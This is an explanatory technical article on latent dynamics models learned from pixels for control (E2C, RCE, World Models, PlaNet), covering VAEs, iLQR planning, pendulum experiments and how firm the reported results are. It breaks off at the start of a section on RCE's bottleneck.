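# Latent Dynamics Models Learned from Pixels for Control: E2C, RCE, World Models and PlaNet

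## Controlling a system that is seen only through images

A latent dynamics model learns to turn camera images into a short vector, the latent state, and to predict how that vector changes when an agent acts. A robot or game-playing program can use the model to compare courses of action without generating the images they would lead to. The approach is part of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how its surroundings respond and uses that knowledge to decide what to do.

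Four systems shaped this line of work. *Embed to Control* (Watter, Springenberg et al., 2015) introduced E2C, which learns a latent space simple enough for a classical planner. *Robust Locally-Linear Controllable Embedding* (Banijamali, Shu et al., 2018) introduced RCE, which reworks E2C's training objective to cope with random disturbances. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) presented a system that trains an image compressor, then a predictor, and puts a very small controller on top. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap et al., 2019) introduced PlaNet, which trains its parts together and replans at every step. The four papers differ over whether the compressor and predictor should be trained together and how much planning inside the model adds.

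Much of this work now goes under the name "world model", which people also use for video generators. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model should predict or how to build one.

### A pendulum on camera

A motor turns a pendulum while a fixed camera films it. Two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity, describe the pendulum's state completely. In *From Pixels to Torques*, Wahlström, Schön and Deisenroth (2015) simulated such a system with an arm one metre long and one kilogram in weight. Every 0.2 seconds, their agent received a greyscale image of 51 by 51 pixels, or 2,601 numbers, and returned one number, the torque. The agent had to swing the arm up and hold it there.

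In the notation of Watter and colleagues, $s_t$ is the true state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the action, and the state evolves as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t) + \xi_t$$

where $f$ is a smooth function that the agent does not know and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The agent receives an image $x_t$ of the state and never $s_t$ itself. A cost grows with the distance from the goal and with the effort of the action, and the agent should choose actions that keep the total cost over time as low as possible. Hafner and colleagues pose the same problem with a reward to maximise. They write $o_t$ for the image, $a_t$ for the action and $s_t$ for the hidden state, both in the environment and in the model, which can confuse anyone who reads the papers side by side.

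Watter and colleagues name two obstacles to planning directly on pixels, the first of which is the size of the input. Their planner, iLQR, repeatedly approximates the dynamics as linear around a trial trajectory, and a linear map needs one coefficient for every pair of input and output numbers. The pendulum's true state has two numbers, so the map needs four coefficients per time step, compared with almost 6.8 million for 2,601 pixels.

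The other obstacle is that pixel values change very non-linearly with motion. When the arm turns by a few degrees, some pixels switch from dark to light and others from light to dark, and none change in proportion to the angle. This also makes the distance between two images a poor measure of how far apart the arm's positions are. If the arm is a thin line, an image of it 20 degrees from upright shares hardly more pixels with the upright image than one at 90 degrees does. A planner that tried to reduce the pixel difference step by step would have almost no gradient to follow.

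### What a single image hides

A single image can also lack information needed to predict what comes next, and compression cannot recover it. A still picture of a pendulum ten degrees left of upright looks the same whether the arm is rising or falling. Planners generally rely on the Markov property, which means that older history adds nothing to the prediction once the current state and action are known. A single image of the pendulum lacks this property, although the pendulum's true state has it. The standard formal description of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state evolves under the agent's actions and each observation reveals only part of it.

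Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved this in general in *Frozen in a Frame*. An image rendered without motion blur depends only on the positions of objects, so anything an encoder computes from that image does too. No encoder, however large, can recover a velocity that the positions don't determine. As an illustration, they simulated a pendulum and a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole), each started twice from the same position with opposite velocities. The first frames were identical and the later ones diverged. A model that predicts the next latent state from one such frame can at best predict an average over the possible velocities.

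Current systems still run into this limitation. Zhang and colleagues tested the released weights of LeWM, a 2026 model that learns to predict the encoding of the next single frame, on four tasks. A linear readout of the latent state recovered positions with an $R^2$ of about 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For velocities, the readout did no better than chance, even when it had the encodings of three consecutive frames. The proof does not explain the three-frame result, since two exact positions determine a velocity. Presumably, even small errors in the encoded positions are large compared with the change in position between frames. Standard benchmarks can also hide the weakness. In PushT, where the agent pushes a block around a table, the simulator applies maximal damping, so objects do not coast.

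The simplest remedy is to include more than one image in each observation. If $x_t$ is the last two images stacked together, the difference between them shows the motion. Watter and colleagues did this for their pendulum, drawn at 48 by 48 pixels, and Banijamali and colleagues allow the observation to be a buffer of as many images as the system requires. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) traces the technique through agents that play Atari games. DQN took the last four frames as input, and its successor DRQN replaced the stack with a recurrent network that received one frame at a time.

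Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025), in *Simple, Good, Fast*, measured how much frame stacking matters in a world model for Atari games that has no memory and relies on stacked frames and actions. Without frame stacking, the agent scored lower in all five games they checked and failed completely in Boxing and Breakout. Its score fell only slightly in Kung Fu Master. They suspect this is because the enemies in that game face the way they are walking, so a single frame shows their direction.

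Stacking gives the model only the most recent frames. In one of PlaNet's tasks the camera stays still and the cart can roll out of the picture, so the cart may be missing from both of the last two frames. The other remedy is a memory, a vector $h_t$ that a recurrent network updates at every step from its previous value, the latest latent state and the latest action. World Models and PlaNet both use one. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats memory as part of estimating the state, since an agent may need facts that no longer appear on screen, such as where an object was before something covered it. The proof by Zhang and colleagues does not apply to recurrent systems, because their state does not depend on one frame alone. Robine and colleagues object that memory makes the model slower and more complicated, and they ask whether short-range problems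 need it. Two frames are enough for a pendulum in full view.

### The parts of a latent model

Three learned functions make up the core of these systems, usually neural networks:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_t = \mathrm{dec}(z_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = f^{\mathrm{lat}}(z_t, u_t)$$

The encoder maps an image to the latent state $z_t$, a vector with far fewer entries than the image has pixels. The decoder maps a latent state back to an image. The transition model, or latent dynamics, predicts the next latent state $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ from the current one and the action, where the hat marks a prediction. Feeding each prediction back into the transition model produces a rollout, a simulated sequence of any length. A rollout uses the encoder only once, for the starting image.

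Nothing forces $z_t$ to equal the true state, and Banijamali and colleagues note that control needs only a suitable embedding. For example, Wahlström and colleagues used two latent dimensions to represent a pendulum's angle. An angle wraps around, so a single number would have to jump somewhere in each full turn, while a point can move around a circle in the plane without jumping. After training, the encoded images formed a circle. The latent state did not include velocity. Instead, the transition model received the two most recent latent states and actions, $\hat{z}_{t+1} = f^{\mathrm{lat}}(z_t, u_t, z_{t-1}, u_{t-1})$, from which it could compute the motion. E2C stacks the images before the encoder, so its latent state has to hold both position and velocity.

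Planning never requires an image, but the decoder is useful during training because it must reconstruct the image from the latent state. This prevents representation collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector, making prediction perfect but control impossible. Wahlström and colleagues also found that minimizing the reconstruction error was crucial for predicting several steps ahead. Without it, the latent states predicted by their transition model no longer matched those produced by their encoder.

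### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input. In a plain autoencoder, nothing stops the codes from gathering in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and a point from an empty region decodes to nonsense (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). This is a serious problem for control because a transition model is never exactly right, and its predictions may well land in those regions.

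*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which fills the gaps by making the code random. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors, $q(z \mid x)$, normally a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry. The decoder gives a distribution over images, $p(x \mid z)$. A fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, describes where latent vectors should lie before any image arrives. It is usually a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one.

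Ideally, training would maximise $p(x)$, the probability that the model gives to the images in the data. That requires a sum over every latent vector that could have produced each image, which is out of reach for a neural network decoder. Kingma and Welling maximise a computable lower limit, the variational bound:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

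The first term on the right measures how well the model reconstructs an image. The encoder maps the image to a distribution over latent vectors, and the decoder maps a vector drawn from it to a distribution over images. The term is higher the more probable the original image is under this second distribution. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it amounts to the negative squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels.

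The second term is a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. For one latent entry and the standard prior, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has zero penalty and carries no information about the image. Moving the mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2. Keeping the mean at 0 but shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1, which makes the code ten times more precise, raises it to about 1.8. Encoding more detail increases the penalty, so training keeps only the detail that improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty.

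The bound is lower than the true $\log p(x)$ by another KL divergence, the one between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of latent vectors given the image. A poor encoder therefore makes the bound loose, and Banijamali and colleagues criticize E2C partly for this kind of looseness.

Drawing $z$ at random would normally block the gradients that adjust the encoder, so Kingma and Welling write it as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. The randomness is then only in $\epsilon$, and the gradients flow through $\mu$ and $\sigma$. One draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of about a hundred. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes that a VAE with the noise set to zero and the prior term dropped is a classical autoencoder.

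A VAE maps each image to a small cloud of latent vectors, so nearby vectors have to decode to similar images, and a slightly wrong prediction still decodes to a meaningful one. But a VAE alone doesn't model time or actions. It treats the frames of a film as unordered images, so consecutive frames may end up far apart in the latent space. World Models keeps the VAE as it is and adds a predictor afterwards. E2C, RCE and PlaNet each introduce their own bound that includes the transition model. E2C's bound covers pairs of images, RCE's covers the next image given the current one, and PlaNet's covers whole sequences.

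### Planning a little way ahead

Once a model exists, the agent can search it for good actions. The usual scheme is model-predictive control, or MPC. The agent encodes the current observation, searches for the sequence of $K$ actions with the lowest predicted cost, executes the first action, and then throws the rest of the plan away and starts again from the new image. Wahlström and colleagues choose the actions that minimise

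$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \|\hat{z}_t - z_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 + \lambda \|u_t\|^2$$

where $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the encoding of a picture of the goal and $\lambda$ sets the price of effort. They planned 15 steps ahead, three seconds of pendulum time, with $\lambda = 0.01$.

Replanning at every step takes extra computation, but it limits the damage from a wrong model because each new image resets the starting point before errors build up over a long rollout. E2C plans ten steps ahead and starts each search from the previous plan, which reduces the computation. PlaNet starts each search from scratch to avoid getting stuck near an old plan. It uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences and then samples again around the best ones.

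The formula above specifies the task with a goal image, as E2C does. One photograph of the finished job replaces a hand-written cost, and the training data need no rewards. But this works only if distance in the latent space reflects how much of the task remains, which a plain VAE does not guarantee. A single still image also cannot specify a speed. Zhang and colleagues show that if the cost compares only the final latent state with the encoding of one static frame, stopping at the goal and speeding through it score the same. Stacked observations avoid this, since two identical frames show the system at rest. A cost summed over every step, like the one above, also helps, because an arm that overshoots the top accumulates cost on the other side.

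The alternative is a reward, a number that the environment returns at each step. Rewards can express tasks that no picture captures, such as running as fast as possible. PlaNet learns to predict rewards from the latent state, so its planner can add them up without decoding an image. World Models uses rewards only to train its controller, not its encoder or predictor. In the car-racing task, this controller computes each action directly from the latent state and the memory, without search.

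### Forerunners, and the four systems by part

*Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies* (Lange and Riedmiller, 2010) had already used deep autoencoders to learn control from synthesized and real images without hand-designed image processing. Watter and colleagues point out that these autoencoders learned to compress images but did not account for the transitions between states.

Wahlström and colleagues closed that gap early in 2015. They trained the encoder and dynamics model together by minimising the sum of the reconstruction error and the error in predicting the next image, and they let the agent collect its own data. The agent began with one random trial, then alternated between retraining on all the data so far and acting by MPC, with a random action one time in five. After 15 trials, or 1,500 images, it brought the pendulum to within ten degrees of the target and kept it there in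 almost 90% of runs. PILCO, a strong method of the time, learned faster when given the true angle and velocity, but failed every time when it used the features of a separately trained autoencoder. Watter and colleagues, who published E2C later that year, saw two weaknesses in the approach: it needed a preliminary linear compression of the images (from 2,601 numbers to 50 for the pendulum), and nothing in it kept long predictions from diverging or made the learned dynamics easy to linearise.

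The table sets out how the four main systems fill each role.

| System | Encoder | Transition model | Training | Choice of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2C | VAE encoder on one image or two stacked images | Locally linear; a network outputs the matrices | Joint, on pairs of successive images | iLQR or a similar planner towards a goal image |
| RCE | Random encoder, plus a second one for training that also uses the next image | Locally linear around a random reference point | Joint, on the next image given the current one | iLQR towards a goal state |
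| World Models | VAE encoder on single frames | Recurrent network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians | Separate: VAE, then predictor, then controller | Small linear controller that evolutionary search tunes for reward |
| PlaNet | Convolutional encoder that combines the image with a recurrent memory | Recurrent state-space model (RSSM), part deterministic and part random | Joint, on sequences of images and rewards | CEM on predicted reward, with a new plan at each step |

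## Locally linear transitions: E2C

Watter and colleagues built E2C around iLQR, an existing planner that needs a linear approximation of the dynamics at every step of a trajectory. E2C trains a network to output this approximation directly. Most of the model's design follows from how iLQR uses the approximation.

### How iLQR finds actions

Li and Todorov developed iLQR to compute reaching movements for a simulated human arm, in *Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator Design for Nonlinear Biological Movement Systems* (2004). The method starts from a trial sequence of actions, which may all be zero, and the trajectory they produce. It then alternates between a backward and a forward pass until the trajectory stops changing. The backward pass works from the last step to the first, and at each step it replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation and computes the best correction to the action.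 The forward pass simulates the system with the corrected actions to get a new trajectory. *Square Root Gauss-Newton iLQR* (2026) describes both passes in their current form.

In E2C the planner works on latent states. If $\delta z_t$ and $\delta u_t$ are small departures from the trial trajectory, the linear approximation is

$$\delta z_{t+1} \approx A_t\,\delta z_t + B_t\,\delta u_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and $B_t$ holds the derivatives with respect to the action. Such matrices of derivatives are called Jacobians. The cost of each step is quadratic:

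$$c(z_t, u_t) = (z_t - z_{\mathrm{goal}})^\top R_z\,(z_t - z_{\mathrm{goal}}) + u_t^\top R_u\,u_t$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{goal}}$ is the encoding of the goal image, and the matrices $R_z$ and $R_u$ weight the penalties on distance from the goal and on control effort. When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the planner can find the best action by solving a linear equation instead of searching.

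Suppose the latent state is a single number, currently 1, and the goal is 0. An action $u$ moves the state to $z' = 1 + 0.5u$, and the cost is $(z')^2 + 0.1u^2$. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives $(1 + 0.5u) + 0.2u = 0$, so $u \approx -1.43$ and $z' \approx 0.29$. An action of $-2$ would reach the goal exactly, but its cost would be 0.4, compared with about 0.29 for the minimizing action.

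The same calculation works from any starting value $z$. The best action is $-1.43z$ and the resulting cost is $0.29z^2$. This is what makes longer plans cheap to compute. With two steps to plan, the backward pass solves the last step first, for every possible state at once, and adds its cost of $0.29(z')^2$ to the cost of the first step. The first step then has to minimise $1.29(z')^2 + 0.1u^2$. Its solution is $u \approx -1.53$, which takes the state to 0.24, and the second action of $-0.34$ takes it to 0.07. In matrix form, the correction at each step is proportional to the departure from the trial trajectory, with the gain

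$$K_t = (B_t^\top S_{t+1} B_t + R_u)^{-1} B_t^\top S_{t+1} A_t$$

plus a term that shifts the trial action itself. The matrix $S_{t+1}$ is the weight on the next state, including the cost of everything after it. In the one-step example $A = 1$, $B = 0.5$, $S = 1$ and $R_u = 0.1$, and the formula gives 1.43 again.

Those dynamics were exactly linear, so one pass was enough. Now suppose the true rule is $z' = z + 0.5u + 0.1u^2$. Around the trial action $u = 0$ the linear approximation is the same as before, so iLQR again picks $-1.43$, but the state lands at 0.49 instead of the predicted 0.29. The next pass linearises around $-1.43$, where the slope is only 0.21, and picks $-1.17$. The pass after that picks $-1.35$, and the sequence settles at about $-1.28$. The more the dynamics curve, the less accurate each correction is, and with enough curvature the sequence can fail to settle.

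Differential dynamic programming, an older method related to iLQR, handles curvature by including the second derivatives of the dynamics. *Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator With Variational Equation-Based Discretization* (2024) notes that iLQR leaves those terms out. Omitting them saves a great deal of computation. On an arm with ten state variables and six muscle controls, Li and Todorov measured 6.6 seconds for iLQR and 185 seconds for differential dynamic programming, and iLQR also found a movement with a lower value of the cost function. They warned that iLQR finds only a locally best trajectory, and suggested restarting it from several trial sequences.

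To use iLQR on images, Watter and colleagues required a latent state that holds enough information to reconstruct the image and allows accurate prediction of the next latent state. They also required a linear function to approximate that prediction well for every action the agent might take.

### A network that outputs the linear model

E2C's transition network outputs the matrices of a locally linear model, which are used directly to predict the next latent state. iLQR therefore doesn't need to differentiate the network during planning, as it would if the network output the next latent state instead.

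The encoder is that of a VAE, so training draws the latent state $z_t$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$. The transition network receives $z_t$ and outputs a matrix $A_t$, a matrix $B_t$ and an offset vector $o_t$. The prediction for the next latent state is another Gaussian:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(A_t \mu_t + B_t u_t + o_t,\; C_t\big), \qquad C_t = A_t \Sigma_t A_t^\top + H_t$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the encoder's covariance and $H_t$ is an estimate of the system's noise. A decoder then maps both $z_t$ and $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ to images, as a probability for each black-and-white pixel. During planning, iLQR works with the means and ignores the spread.

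For the pendulum, the encoder compresses 4,608 pixels to a three-dimensional latent state. The encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 800 units, while the transition network has two layers of 100. In their response to the reviewers, which NIPS published online with the reviews, the authors reported that larger latent states did not improve control for any method they tried and made planning extremely slow.

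A full matrix $A_t$ has as many entries as the square of the latent dimension. Watter and colleagues reduce this by writing it as the identity plus a rank-one matrix:

$$A_t = I + v_t r_t^\top$$

The network then outputs only the two vectors $v_t$ and $r_t$. For an eight-dimensional latent state, that is 16 numbers instead of the 64 in the full matrix $A_t$. If $v_t$ is zero, the matrix leaves the state unchanged, which is a reasonable starting guess when little changes between two frames. Otherwise it shifts the state along $v_t$ in proportion to the state's dot product with $r_t$. This form also simplifies training, because the loss needs the determinant of $A_t$, which is just $1 + v_t^\top r_t$. The computer can therefore evaluate the loss and its gradients for a whole batch with plain sums.

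Actions enter the prediction without any encoding, and the matrices depend only on the latent state. For a given state, doubling the torque therefore always doubles its effect on the prediction. Control engineers call such a model control-affine, meaning that it is the sum of a drift that doesn't depend on the action and a term proportional to the action. *Learning Control-Affine Reduced-Order Models via Autoencoders* (2026) imposes this structure on latent dynamics and trains the autoencoder together with them, because an autoencoder trained alone may learn features that don't fit the structure.

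The overall model can still be strongly non-linear, since the matrices change from one latent state to the next. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) similarly calls transitions "locally linear" if a linear model can describe them near a state or trajectory, with coefficients that may vary across states and over time.

### The loss and the latent KL term

Training uses triples of an observation, an action and the next observation. For each triple, E2C minimises

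$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = {} & -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_t \mid z_t) + \log p(x_{t+1} \mid \hat{z}_{t+1})\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid x_t)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \\
& + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{q}(\hat{z}_{t+1} \mid \mu_t, u_t)\,\|\,q(z_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the VAE objective with its sign reversed, except that the model also has to reconstruct the next image from the predicted latent state. The second line is E2C's addition. It compares the predicted distribution over the next latent state, $\hat{q}$, with the distribution that the encoder produces from the actual next image. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.25 for the plane and the pendulum and 1 for the larger tasks. (Banijamali and colleagues object that the total is not a bound on the likelihood of a whole sequence.)

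The second line is needed because the model can produce the right next image even when the transition model's predictions don't match the encoder's outputs. Suppose that the latent state has one entry and that the encoder places every image between $-2$ and 2. The transition model could add 10 to each of its predictions, and the decoder could learn to reconstruct images from both the original and the shifted values. Every one-step prediction would then decode to the correct image. But a plan feeds each prediction back into the transition network, which has trained only on inputs between $-2$ and 2, so its output for an input near 10 could be anything. Watter and colleagues describe this kind of latent point, which the decoder can turn into an image but the encoder would never produce.

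The latent KL term penalizes mismatch between the predicted and encoded latent distributions. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 between their means gives a divergence of 0.5, while a gap of 10 gives 5,000. The reconstruction terms keep the encoder from reducing this penalty by collapsing the latent representation.

On the pendulum, Watter and colleagues trained a version of E2C without the latent KL term. Its next-image prediction loss was 87.7, about the same as the full model's 89.3. In control, however, the full model succeeded from 90% of starting positions, while the version without the term never succeeded. The average trajectory cost in the simulator was 15 for the full model and 213 for the version without the term. Models with equally good one-step predictions can thus perform very differently once a planner chains the predictions together, which is good evidence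 for Watter and colleagues' account of the term.

Levine, Chow and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in *Prediction, Consistency, Curvature* on a later model with a comparable term. Removing the term reduced the share of time steps the system spent at the goal from 35.7% to zero on the plane, but only from 58.7% to 52.3% on the pendulum. The term therefore seems to matter in both models, although its effect on a given task depends on the rest of the design.

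During training, the latent space first unfolded, then the model got past the trivial solution of outputting the dataset's average image, and finally the latent KL term decreased. Watter and colleagues found that the Adam optimiser and orthogonal weight initialisation were both essential for stable training.

### Comparing the variants

Two other variants test whether the locally linear form matters. Global E2C uses the same matrices $A$ and $B$ and offset $o$ for every latent state. In non-linear E2C, a network predicts the next latent state directly, and the planner computes the network's Jacobians as needed. Both variants keep the joint training and the latent KL term.

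In the planar task, an agent starts at a random position along the top of a 40 by 40 image and has to reach the bottom right corner while avoiding six round obstacles. The observation is one image and the latent state has two dimensions. The agent plans 40 actions in advance and executes them without receiving another image, so model errors can accumulate. In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing the arm up from rest with a motor too weak to lift it directly, then keep it upright, and it replans as it goes. Watter and colleagues trained on 3,000 random transitions for the plane and 15,000 for the pendulum. They sampled the states at random, so the data covered states that an agent applying random torques from rest would seldom reach.

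A run counted as a success if the system reached the goal and stayed close to it. The real cost is the total cost of the executed actions in the simulator, computed from the true state with the same cost function for every model. The last row shows the cost when the planner has the true dynamics.

| Transition model | Plane: success | Plane: real cost | Pendulum: success | Pendulum: real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
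| Locally linear (E2C) | 100% | 25.1 ± 5.3 | 90% | 15.4 ± 3.4 |
| Globally linear | 100% | 27.3 ± 9.7 | 0% | 125.1 ± 10.7 |
| Non-linear | 96.6% | 42.3 ± 16.4 | 63.3% | 37.4 ± 12.4 |
| Locally linear, no latent KL term | not reported | not reported | 0% | 213.2 ± 84.3 |
| True dynamics | not reported | 20.2 ± 4.2 | not reported | 9.8 ± 2.4 |

The variants have similar success rates on the planar task because its true dynamics are linear with a single set of matrices everywhere except at the borders. The simulator adds the action to the agent's position, and the obstacles affect only the cost. A globally linear model is therefore the right model for this task, and the locally linear one gains little from its extra freedom. The difference between their costs, 25.1 and 27.3, is well within the spread of either figure. The non-linear variant also reached the goal almost every time, but by routes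 with a higher cost. Autoencoders with separately trained dynamics never reached it.

The pendulum is a good test of whether one linear model is enough, because gravity pulls the arm back towards rest near the hanging position and pushes it away from upright near the top. In the pendulum that Li and Todorov simulated, the slope of the angular acceleration with respect to the angle is $-9.8$ at the bottom and $+9.8$ at the top, and one linear model of angle and velocity cannot have both slopes. A learned encoder might in principle bend the state space until one set of matrices fits, but this did not happen in Global E2C with three latent dimensions.

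The same problem has appeared in newer work. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) fitted a linear autoencoder and linear latent dynamics to 2,000 trajectories of a non-linear arm. The encoder still captured the unstable direction of motion, but the linear dynamics were poor, and the resulting controllers stabilised neither the arm nor its linear approximation.

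Non-linear E2C is the more interesting baseline because it can represent the pendulum's dynamics. It predicted the next image better than E2C, with a loss of 72.6 against 89.3, but was worse at control. One NIPS reviewer singled out this result as very interesting. Watter and colleagues' explanation is that nothing guarantees that a freely learned non-linear model is close to linear for all sizes of action. iLQR then plans with a poor approximation, which does the most harm near an unstable point such as the upright position, where small errors grow quickly. In E2C the prediction is linear in the action by construction, so for a given state iLQR doesn't need to approximate it.

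This fits the results, and the pendulum's physics also suits the structure, since torque is an additive term in the angular acceleration. But the experiment does not isolate the cause. The paper does not report how strongly the non-linear model curved, and the two variants also differ in how their networks produce the prediction, so one may have been easier to train.

### Whether A is the local slope

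E2C's guarantee is weaker for the current state than for the action. iLQR needs $A_t$ to be the slope of the dynamics at a point, but a network can predict well at that point with a different matrix. Suppose the latent state has one entry, $z$, and its true successor is $z^2$. The network could output $A = z$ and $o = 0$, or $A = 2z$ and $o = -z^2$, or $A = 0$ and $o = z^2$. All three predict correctly at $z$, but only the second is the tangent. The coefficients computed at $z = 1$ predict 1.1, 1.2 and 1.0 respectively for the successor of a neighbouring state of 1.1, where the true value is 1.21. A planner using the third set would treat the current state as having no influence on the next one.

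Levine and colleagues argue that nothing in the loss of E2C or RCE explicitly controls the curvature, since the matrices are not the Jacobians of the dynamics. They write the matrices of both models as functions of the state and the action. But Watter and colleagues define E2C's matrices as functions of the state alone, so $B_t$ is the exact derivative with respect to the action and the objection applies only to $A_t$.

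Even there, E2C's random sampling somewhat favours the tangent coefficients. The network computes the matrices from the random draw $z_t$, but the predicted mean applies them to the centre $\mu_t$. In the example above, if the draw misses the centre by a small amount $\epsilon$, the tangent coefficients give an error of only $\epsilon^2$. The other two solutions give errors proportional to $\epsilon$, which the latent KL term penalises. This effect weakens as the encoder's noise shrinks. With a very precise encoder, $z_t$ is almost exactly $\mu_t$, and the loss is nearly the same for all three solutions.

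### How firm the numbers are

The caption of the published results gives five starting positions for the plane and 30 for the pendulum. Five starts could not produce the plane's 96.6% success rate, because each start would count for 20 percentage points. In their response to the NIPS reviewers, the authors state that they computed success rates from 30 starting states on all tasks, and 29 out of 30 is 96.7%. The five may refer to the plane's trajectory costs.

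On the pendulum, E2C succeeded from 27 of 30 starts (90%) and the non-linear variant from 19 (63.3%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 74% to 97% for E2C and 46% to 78% for the non-linear variant. The ranking is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap was also larger before publication, when the response to the reviewers listed 46% for the non-linear variant and the same 90% for E2C. The 0% results are much more reliable, because a working controller would be very unlikely to fail all 30 runs.

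These intervals cover only the choice of starting position. Results also vary between training runs, since the same code with different random weights can learn a different latent space. Banijamali and colleagues retrained E2C for their comparison with RCE and, without noise in the dynamics, matched the original success rates, with 100% on the plane and 90% on the pendulum over 20 runs. Levine and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained ten E2C models per task and gave each one ten control problems. On the plane, the system spent 5.5% of its time steps at the goal on average across the ten models, and 36.5% with the best one. On the pendulum, the figures were 46.8% and 89.7%. This measure is stricter than a success rate because the time needed to reach the goal counts against the model, but that does not explain the gap between the average model and the best. Levine and colleagues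 fault the earlier papers for relying on the best model and not reporting how much training runs vary. Variation on that scale could by itself produce a gap like the one between E2C and its non-linear variant, and Watter and colleagues' table does not show whether it did.

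## Inference under noisy dynamics: RCE

Banijamali and colleagues argue that E2C handles noisy dynamics badly, where the same push rarely moves a cart to exactly the same place twice. E2C's loss does not measure the probability of the recorded sequence, and its encoder ignores the next image, which is the only evidence of how noise affected the transition. RCE keeps the locally linear transitions, the stacked images and iLQR, but changes the probability model and how training infers the latent states.

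### Pairs of images and whole sequences

If the observations have the Markov property, the probability of a sequence of $T$ images splits into the probability of the opening image and the probability of each later image given its predecessor and the action:

$$\log p(x_{1:T} \mid u_{1:T-1}) = \log p(x_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$$

E2C instead adds up a bound on the joint probability of each pair, and every pair brings its own $\log p(x_t)$:

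$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(x_t, x_{t+1} \mid u_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big[\log p(x_t) + \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\big]$$

The log-probability of a sequence of 100 images contains one term for how probable an image is by itself, while the sum of log-probabilities over consecutive pairs contains 99. If a model gives every single image a log-probability of $-50$ and every transition $-5$, a sequence of three images has a log-probability of $-60$, but its two pairs add up to $-110$. With black-and-white pixels, the extra terms are never positive, so the pair sum stays below the true value. It is still useless as a bound, because no improvement to the encoder can close the gap.

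Karl, Soelch and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Bayes Filters*, had already objected that E2C's loss is not a correct lower bound on the likelihood of the data. They considered E2C's use of stacked frames, which RCE does not change, a more serious fault because it turns a time-series problem into training an ordinary autoencoder on prepared samples.

The objection to the pairs is weaker for E2C's own training data. Watter and colleagues drew states at random and recorded one transition from each, so the pairs were unconnected and maximising the joint probability of each pair is legitimate. But iLQR needs only the transition model, not how common an image is, and a loss that models $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$ directly fits only the distribution that control depends on.

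### What the next image reveals

E2C's encoder infers $z_t$ from the current image alone, and its decoder must reconstruct the next image from a sample of the predicted latent state. This works without noise, because an accurate prediction matches the state the system actually reaches. When the dynamics are noisy, the sample contains no information about which of the possible next states occurred.

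For example, an agent might move along a line with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, while each image fixes its position to within 0.1. It aims for position 0 and lands at 1.5. The next image shows where it landed, but E2C samples the position from a distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the decoder usually receives a wrong position and can at best learn to produce a blurred image. The KL divergence between this distribution and the exact posterior given the next image is about 159, and the variational bound falls short of the true log-probability by the same amount. If the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1 and the agent landed on target, the shortfall would be about 0.15.

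Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) later studied this problem in general in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, and called it the conditioning gap. It arises when an inference network lacks an input on which the exact distribution depends, and neither a larger network nor a more flexible family of distributions removes it. The network must give the same distribution for all cases that look alike to it. Training makes this shared distribution something like the product of the exact ones, rather than their average, so it is small wherever any one of them is small. If the hidden state could lie in either of two separate places, the shared distribution can be a narrow peak between them, where the state almost certainly is not.

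Bayer and colleagues tested networks with and without the missing inputs on traffic flow, handwritten digits and the flight of aerial vehicles. The networks with complete inputs modeled the data better and made better predictions over several steps. The gap vanishes when the dynamics are deterministic or when the observation alone determines the latent state. Several earlier studies had found hardly any benefit from complete inputs, and Bayer and colleagues suspect that their data mostly fell into these two cases, as the standard reinforcement learning simulators do. If this is right, E2C should work well without noise and perform worse as noise grows.

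### A bottleneck between two images

RCE models the next image given the current one and the action:

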